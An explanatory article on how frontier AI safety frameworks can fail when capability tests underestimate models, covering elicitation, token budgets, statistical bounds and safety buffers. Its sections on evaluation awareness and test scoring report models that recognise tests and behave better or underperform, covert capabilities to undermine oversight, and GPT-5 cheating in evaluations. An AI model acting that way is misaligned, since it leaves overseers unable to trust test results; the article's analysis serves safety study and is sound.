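# Robustness of frontier safety frameworks to misjudged capabilities and unforeseen risks

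## Frontier safety frameworks and what it means for one to be robust

A frontier safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep catastrophic risk from its most capable models at an acceptable level. These risks are mostly biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

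A developer that writes such a policy has to decide in advance which dangers to look for. It then has to trust its tests to find them and its protections to work. Any of these judgments can be wrong, and a framework is robust to the extent that it keeps risk acceptable when they are.

There is no universal standard for what counts as catastrophic or acceptable, so each developer sets its own threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on the subject has a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A framework can therefore work well against the harms it defines as catastrophic and still leave out disasters that a legislature would want it to cover.

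### What a framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. OpenAI's document follows this structure closely enough to serve as an example.

In risk identification, the developer traces the routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe (threat models) and names the abilities a model would need for each. OpenAI puts a type of risk on its main list only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, the harm is severe, OpenAI can measure the ability that leads to it, people could not cause it with the tools of 2021, and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, three types of risk met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds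 up AI research.

Under the measurability criterion, a risk that nobody can yet test for stays off the main list, however bad it would be. OpenAI keeps a second list, for research, that includes some of these risks. It also includes abilities that could undermine the rest of the framework, such as "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

Risk assessment means gathering evidence about what a model can do, mostly by testing for dangerous abilities, and setting rules for interpreting the results. Risk mitigation means matching safeguards to levels of ability. A safeguard can be anything that lowers the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or protecting its files from theft. Risk governance determines who makes the decisions, who checks that staff follow the policy, and what outsiders get to see.

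### One threshold, followed through

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The condition is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's biological and chemical category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could already find does not qualify.

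OpenAI must then hold the model under security controls that meet its High standard. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must also have safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard. For each plausible known route to severe harm through misuse, OpenAI has to make at least one of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not use the model to cause that harm.

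A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry a biological threat through its whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The 2025 text prescribes no safeguards for this level and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what a Critical standard would be.

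OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in several steps, each of which involves judgement. Each covered model first goes through automated tests, with the scores that indicate a possible crossing set in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The scores inform the group's finding but do not settle it. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed, a second report must cover how the harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

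OpenAI may also relax the requirements in the "then" part if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company.

OpenAI had reason to apply its Critical rule for cybersecurity in August 2026. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. After testing Astra, then an unreleased model, the company concluded that it could not rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced tighter isolation and monitoring for Astra and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new controls. The 2025 rule is broader and calls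 for halting all further development until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI did not say whether the new controls amounted to that standard, and being unable to rule out that a model has reached the threshold is not quite the same as finding that it has. Outsiders can therefore see that the threshold changed what the company did, but they cannot tell whether it followed its rule exactly.

### Who has frameworks, and what the law adds

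METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Several have since rewritten theirs, and Anthropic's went from version 3.0 to 3.4 during 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force. California's SB 53 (2025) requires companies to write, publish and comply with a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover safety frameworks, as the American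 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In Europe, companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. Signing is optional, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

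The California law requires a developer to describe how it defines thresholds and applies safeguards, but leaves it to the developer to decide where the thresholds should lie and how strong the safeguards should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this as a deliberate bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check what companies say about it.

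Legal duties have also led some companies to keep two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework in place. OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so the statutory duty to comply presumably applies to that one. The Preparedness Framework's stricter promises remain voluntary where they go beyond the law.

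### A rubric for judging them

A law that obliges a company to have a framework does not make it a good one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), Titus proposed nine criteria for a sound framework. It should:

- cover the full breadth of catastrophic risks, unknown future ones included
- state how much risk the developer is willing to accept
- define its thresholds clearly, in numbers where possible
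- describe its tests in detail
- commit to specific safeguards in advance
- choose safeguards that would actually work, erring on the side of caution
- back its promises with governance
- provide for regular updates
- make most test results and methods public

Alaga and colleagues knew of no other published criteria when they wrote their own later that year. They wanted outsiders to be able to grade the frameworks, because they thought companies should not "grade their own homework". Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups, and each criterion has two to four indicators, for a total of 21.

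| Group | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework, if followed, keep risk acceptable? | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
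| | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance: can third parties vouch for both? | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, that any further improvement would be marginal, and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means that the framework gets the core right but has notable gaps, and an F means that it fails almost everywhere. Each letter covers both the quality of the framework and the company's effort, which can differ. The rubric has no rule for grading a company that works very hard on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

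Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of collecting grades. Experts could fill in a survey, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade, read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them and grade again. Alternatively, auditors with access to staff and confidential documents could do the grading. The paper's sample table grades five hypothetical frameworks. Other work has since scored real ones, including *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses 65 weighted criteria.

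The rubric gives its seven criteria no weights, which its designers list as a limitation. They note that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would deserve no praise. Their tentative remedy is a formula:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

Multiplying the group scores has a clear advantage over averaging them, because a score near zero in one group pulls down the whole result. However, the weights can't change how frameworks rank, because they combine into a single constant that scales every framework's total equally. To make one group count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power.

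### Robustness and its price

Alaga and colleagues define robustness as the extent to which a framework accounts for changes in the risk landscape and for failures in its own methods of assessing and reducing risk. They argue that it matters because many AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, so companies may fail to foresee some of them. The methods are also new, so a threat model may be wrong, a test may miss a dangerous ability, or a safeguard may work less well than its designers expected.

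The first of their four indicators is safety margins. A company can build in a margin by putting safeguards in place before a model reaches the threshold that requires them, or by using safeguards that would be adequate for a more capable model. Titus's criticism of OpenAI's original 2023 framework illustrates a thin margin. In that version, the Critical threshold for autonomy included a model's ability to "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company's systems despite the security in place at the time. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk if a model reached that level or was forecast to reach it. Titus pointed out that a model at that level can by definition already get out, which makes the other safeguards ineffective. He argued that OpenAI should not train or possess a model that comes close to that level.

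Redundancies are multiple, complementary methods used for the same purpose, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, after the way the holes in stacked slices rarely line up. Cybersecurity, nuclear power and aviation all rely on it.

Alaga and colleagues use "stress testing" to mean testing the framework itself, whereas most AI safety tests apply to a model. A company might run a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the framework has failed and work out why. It might list worst cases and check whether the framework would protect against each, as nuclear regulators do in deterministic risk assessment. Or it might invite independent critics to challenge the framework's key assumptions.

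The last indicator, revisions, measures whether the company keeps reviewing the framework and updates it where needed. Ideally, the framework would also state the conditions under which it is valid and the points at which the company must update it before continuing development or deployment. A yearly review meets the requirement for ongoing review but doesn't establish these conditions or update points.

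Robustness is easy to confuse with credibility, the other criterion in the effectiveness group. Credibility depends on whether a clear causal story links the framework's tests and safeguards to acceptable risk, whether data support that story and whether experts believe it. Read literally, the question "how likely is this framework to keep risk acceptable?" already includes the chance that its assumptions fail, so the two criteria overlap. They can be separated by judging credibility on whether the plan would work if its assumptions hold, and robustness on what happens if they fail. A company with an excellent, well-validated test for biological risk but no plan for what to do if the test is wrong would deserve a good grade for credibility and a poor one for robustness.

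Making a framework more robust also has downsides, and Alaga and colleagues stress that for some measures these may outweigh the reduction in risk. They ask graders to take this into account but offer no method for weighing the two. For example, a developer that leaves a safety margin by applying biology safeguards to models well short of the High threshold will refuse harmless requests from legitimate researchers every day, while the margin helps only if the tests were wrong. How large the margin should be depends on how often tests are wrong and by how much.

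### Three ways to be wrong

The conditional form of a framework makes it fairly easy to see where it can fail.

Testers can underestimate a model and wrongly conclude that the "if" condition has not been met. For example, a company might release a model that scored below the High threshold for biology, and users might then build better tools around it and get expert-level help that the testers never saw. OpenAI acknowledges this risk by treating any one-off test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

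A framework may also have no "if" for a danger that lies outside its listed categories. A model able to sway an election would cross no threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company removed persuasion from it in 2025 on the ground that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk, with an approach that the company calls exploratory. Risks that nobody has thought to consider are harder to address. None of the four robustness indicators is devoted to finding them, although stress tests and revisions may reveal some.

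Finally, the "then" part can fail. For example, a developer might correctly identify a model as dangerous and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a week after release someone finds a wording that bypasses the refusals.

These errors can compound. When testers underestimate a model's capabilities, the company does not apply the stronger safeguards and releases the model with protections chosen for a weaker one.

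## How capability tests come to underestimate a model

A capability test measures a model under conditions the tester chose, such as which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had and how much computation it could use. Later users can choose other conditions. If the model can do more under those conditions than it did in the test, the test has underestimated it.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes methods such as placing the model in a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps of acting and refining, or having several copies criticise one another's answers. A tester who only asks a question and marks the reply learns what a casual user would get from the model, but a determined user may be able to get far more.

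Developers have sometimes missed even simple steps. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques that any user could have applied, such as asking the model to reason in writing before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. A year later, in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) still acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the abilities a model would need for sabotage.

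The best-measured shortfall in testing today is in computation. Models work in tokens, the word fragments they read and write, and testers cap how many tokens each attempt may use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described trials in which the institute raised its cap to 50 million tokens, alongside similar trials by the security firm Irregular. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. An attempt under the 50-million cap still cost only about $10 on average and never as much as $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

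AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the same effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. This is a problem for frameworks because the abilities of most concern, such as breaking into a defended network from start to finish, involve long tasks. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

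The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger inference budgets than published evaluations usually allow. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

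| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

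The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the spread around both of the large gains is almost as big as the gains. Software scores can still depend on the token budget, despite the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI found that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Evaluators often use large budgets for software tests already, so their scores include most of that gain. On HealthBench, larger budgets made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, small budgets should distort cyber tests more than tests of biological advice, though neither study tested biological advice.

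A test that allows only one attempt can also underestimate a model. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, scores rose by factors ranging from 1.11 on FrontierMath to 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. They deliberately used simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what elicitation could bring out.

Extra training can raise a model's score more than extra attempts, at least for weak models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) took a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, and trained it further on synthetic examples of agents working through security challenges. Its success rate on one hacking benchmark rose from 2.0% to 7.7%, and to 9.6% with a second attempt. Testing the original model once would have measured about a fifth of what it could achieve with modest effort. These success rates are low, and a frontier model that has already had a lot of such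 training may have less to gain.

Testing with small budgets may also understate a model's offensive capabilities more than its defensive ones. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, a defensive one. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, however, and other kinds of defensive work may respond differently to larger budgets.

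### What a run of failures can rule out

To conclude that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs evidence that it cannot do something. The obvious method is to let it try many times and watch it fail. Suppose the model has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true success rate were any higher, an unbroken run of failures would have been less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

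n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Thirty failures in thirty attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition, and five failures would leave the bound at 45%. The approximation is poor for so few trials and would give 60%.

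A success rate of 10% is quite high if the user can try again and can tell which attempt succeeded. With 22 attempts, the chance that at least one works is 90%. AISI paid $10 for an average run, so 22 attempts at that price would cost $220.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the thirty attempts are ten tasks tried three times each, the effective number of trials is smaller than thirty, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If they are thirty different tasks, the bound applies to the average success rate over all tasks of that kind, and the model might still solve a few of them every time. Most importantly, the bound accounts only for bad luck in sampling, and it applies only to the model as tested, with those tools and that budget.

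AISI illustrates the importance of this last point with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. There is about a one-in-five chance that thirty attempts at the smaller budget would all fail. The tester would then correctly calculate an upper bound of 10% for that budget, but a user with the larger budget would succeed at three times that rate. More attempts at 2 million tokens would make the tester more confident in the low estimate without revealing the higher success rate at 50 million.

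### Improvements after the test and tests on earlier versions

Even a careful test goes out of date as people find ways to improve the finished model. The classic treatment, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviews published results on five types of improvement: giving the model tools, prompting it better, building scaffolds around it, selecting the best of several solutions, and generating data for further training. It compares them by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times as much training computation, and some to more than 20 times, well beyond the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, so a wide range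 of people could afford it.

These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built many of these techniques into training, particularly written reasoning and tool use, so the old multiples may not hold for current models. The price of computation still changes after release, however. AISI measured one recent model's time horizon at around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget would have judged low-budget use correctly but underestimated by a factor of six the time horizon users could reach as tokens became cheaper.

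The token budget also affects forecasts. AISI found that the trend in time horizons among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from additional computation. A developer that uses small-budget scores to predict when its models will reach a threshold is likely to estimate too late a date.

A model sometimes changes between testing and release, because developers often send outside testers a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model that is still in training. Few outside testers can count on receiving a later checkpoint, but AISI received two of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If AISI had tested only the earlier checkpoint, its results would not have shown that the model could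 do this.

### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Testing some dangerous abilities directly would be irresponsible, such as by having a model help build a working biological weapon, so testers use stand-ins like exam questions, harmless laboratory problems or hacking exercises in a closed environment. A stand-in can understate the danger by leaving out part of what makes the ability dangerous. For example, short exercises provide little evidence of whether a model can sustain a long operation, and testing the model alone doesn't measure what it could achieve with a skilled person.

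Stand-in tests also become less informative once models score near the top, because a better model can't score much higher.

How capable a model looks can also depend on which measure a reader picks. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published periodic Risk Reports, in which it argues how much risk its models pose and why. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared two figures from the August edition for "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the general skills that the index rewards. The researcher-substitution score is surely more relevant to a threshold about automating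 AI research, and anyone watching only the index would have missed most of the change.

METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Its *Updated Review* of the February report had already found that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and still differed on whether the "if" condition had been met, so the test results alone did not decide it.

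### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on the model acting as it would in real use. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, some models that detect a test may deliberately underperform on it or behave better than they otherwise would.

Most of the measurements come from tests of behaviour. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported on Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down, even in its reasoning.

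For Mythos 5.2, a later model, an investigator with such tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test had affected the model. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct the test results.

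Some evidence suggests that a model that suspects it is being tested is likely to look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to test awareness. Apollo saw so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment for the same model, and its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which awareness might have weakened.

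None of this shows that models hide their abilities in biology or hacking, but it still matters for frameworks because a developer with a very capable model may cite the model's good behavior to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic makes an argument of this kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations as low, up from very low in the previous edition. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the increase, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The report's first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest follows from this claim, because if models cannot easily hide misconduct, finding little of it is a good sign. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models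 might have stronger covert capabilities, and that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent, than it believes. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false.

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might have recognised. Anthropic holds that test awareness only partially undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine them much more in the case that matters, where the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right for behavioural tests, since a model that could hide would pass any number of them. Evidence from inside the model is less open to this objection, and Mowshowitz grants that it offers some reassurance. Outside checks on this part of the report were limited, because Jurkovic, Hua and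 Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could examine the argument but had no independent test results to compare it with.

### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also overestimate a model. A hacking exercise usually contains a planted flaw, so there is a solution to find. A real network may have no such flaw, and its staff may notice the intrusion and shut it down. A model that does well in the exercise has shown a real skill, but its ability to carry out a successful attack on a real network is an inference.

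Generous scoring can inflate results too. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in each run and counted a task as solved if any was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. A person who cannot tell which answers are right would get the lower success rate.

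Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions doubled the score when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but raised it by only 39% when it did not. An attacker testing an exploit learns at once whether it works. Someone following biological instructions may wait weeks for a result and then not know which step went wrong. Scores from tests with instant feedback are therefore a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk.

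Models may also get credit for work they did not do. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Counting those runs as successes would have overstated the model's ability. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions to be more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

Tests in biology measure the potential harm even less directly. OpenAI's High threshold is about meaningful help to a novice, but a model that can answer expert questions about viruses may still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, cannot get the materials and does not know which mistakes matter. The laboratory studies that OpenAI's advisory group can request would be better evidence than more questions, but they are slower and each covers only one group of people using one model.

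Researchers have published far more figures for underestimation than for overestimation, partly because underestimation is easier to measure. Anyone with the money can rerun a benchmark with 20 times the tokens and see whether the score goes up. Measuring how much a score overstates the danger would require watching people attempt something close to the harm itself.

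## Safety margins below capability thresholds

Because tests can miss part of what a model can do, a developer needs a safety margin between the point at which it acts and the point at which it thinks danger begins. Developers have tried to create one in several ways:

- setting an alarm score below the score that would indicate the threshold
- testing at fixed intervals, to limit how far a model can improve unobserved
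- putting safeguards in place before the framework requires them
- treating a threshold as reached unless they can rule it out

An alarm score set below a capability threshold is of little use without a testing interval, because a model can pass both between tests, however low the alarm is set.

### The arithmetic of a six-fold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would test for dangerous capabilities after every four-fold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the capabilities it was concerned about.

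Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in training techniques. If a model was trained with better methods, its effective compute is higher than the computation actually used. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

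Suppose that danger begins at effective compute T, that the buffer is B and that a model can grow by a factor r between tests. The alarm then sits at T/B. In the worst case, a model just misses the alarm and grows by the full factor r before the next test, and someone then finds a way of using it that is worth a further factor g. The model ends up at

(T / B) × r × g

which stays below T only if

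r × g < B

With a 6x buffer and 4x growth between tests, g has to stay below 1.5. To cover that growth and an improvement equivalent to a 5x increase in training compute, Anthropic would have needed a 20x buffer.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, left a smaller safety margin. The company aimed to test its models at every six-fold increase in effective compute, with a buffer of the same size. It also allowed for three months of fine-tuning progress, but the buffer covered either kind of growth alone, not both together.

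| Growth between tests | Buffer | Room left for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023) | 6× | 1.5× |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 6× | none |
| 2× | 6× | 3× |
| 1.2× | 6× | 5× |
| 4× | 20× | 5× |

More frequent testing can serve the same purpose as a larger buffer, although testing at every 20% rise would be a heavy burden. For more dangerous models, Anthropic's 2023 text mentions the options of testing at every two-fold rise or widening the buffer to allow for progress in post-training techniques.

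The calculation assumes that improvements multiply, work equally well on every model and do not overlap. It also assumes that the test triggers exactly where its designers intended. If the test underestimates a model by a factor of two, that error alone exceeds the remaining 1.5-fold margin.

Whether five-fold is a realistic value for g depends on what the testers have already tried. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed gave more than a five-fold gain, but they were comparing models with and without each technique. Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model already included anything that known techniques could bring out for less than 1% of the training cost, so a thorough test should have captured those gains. g then has to cover only techniques that had not yet been invented or that the testers failed to apply. Testing every three months could catch new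 techniques, but this would help only while Anthropic still controlled the model, and not if a copy had been stolen.

A buffer measured in computation also runs out sooner as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined nine-fold rise. At that pace, a six-fold buffer lasts almost ten months and a 1.5-fold remainder about two. In the same example, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold rise in a year. The buffer would then last about five months and the remainder about one.

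### Turning the buffer into a test score

Testers can't directly measure whether a model is "six-fold below the threshold", so someone has to translate that margin into a test score. Anthropic's provisional test for autonomy translated it loosely. The test consisted of five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding a hidden behaviour to an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered a warning if it passed at least half of the tasks.

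Anthropic counted a 10% success rate as a pass because it expected that someone could easily raise that rate much higher. It described setting the limit at half of the tasks as a conservative way to implement the buffer, but published no calculation connecting that limit to a factor of six. Such a calculation would require knowing how pass rates on these tasks rise with effective compute.

With ten attempts per task, the result also depends a fair amount on luck. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If its chance per attempt is 10% on all five tasks, and the tasks and attempts are independent, it will pass three or more tasks about 77% of the time and fail to trigger the alarm the other 23%.

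### What became of the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in a review of its first year under the policy that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the six-fold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

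Anthropic had also finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by lengthening the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic called six months fine for now. Once models are closer to being dangerous, the critic would be uneasy if a company relied on a test from the past six months instead of testing the final model before release. The critic also conceded that testing before release is costly and tempts companies to rush.

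Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the four-fold trigger but replaced the six-fold buffer with informal staff forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next full assessment. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could but did not have to limit further training to less than a four-fold increase. Anthropic had justified the four-fold trigger by noting that it was smaller than the buffer, so dropping the buffer left the policy without a figure that could show whether four-fold was safe.

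Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has neither number. What remains of the margin is looser:

- Anthropic undertakes to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as strong as they are now.
- Its threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is plausible that a system could carry out serious sabotage, so nobody has to prove that it can.
- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

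The last of these sets deadlines for publication but does not limit how far a model can advance between tests. For automated research, the policy leaves open whether to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

### Treating a threshold as reached

In 2024, Anthropic also adopted a different kind of margin. It would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless a full assessment showed that the model was unlikely to reach it, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving the model. In a footnote, the company said it expected a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out their reaching it.

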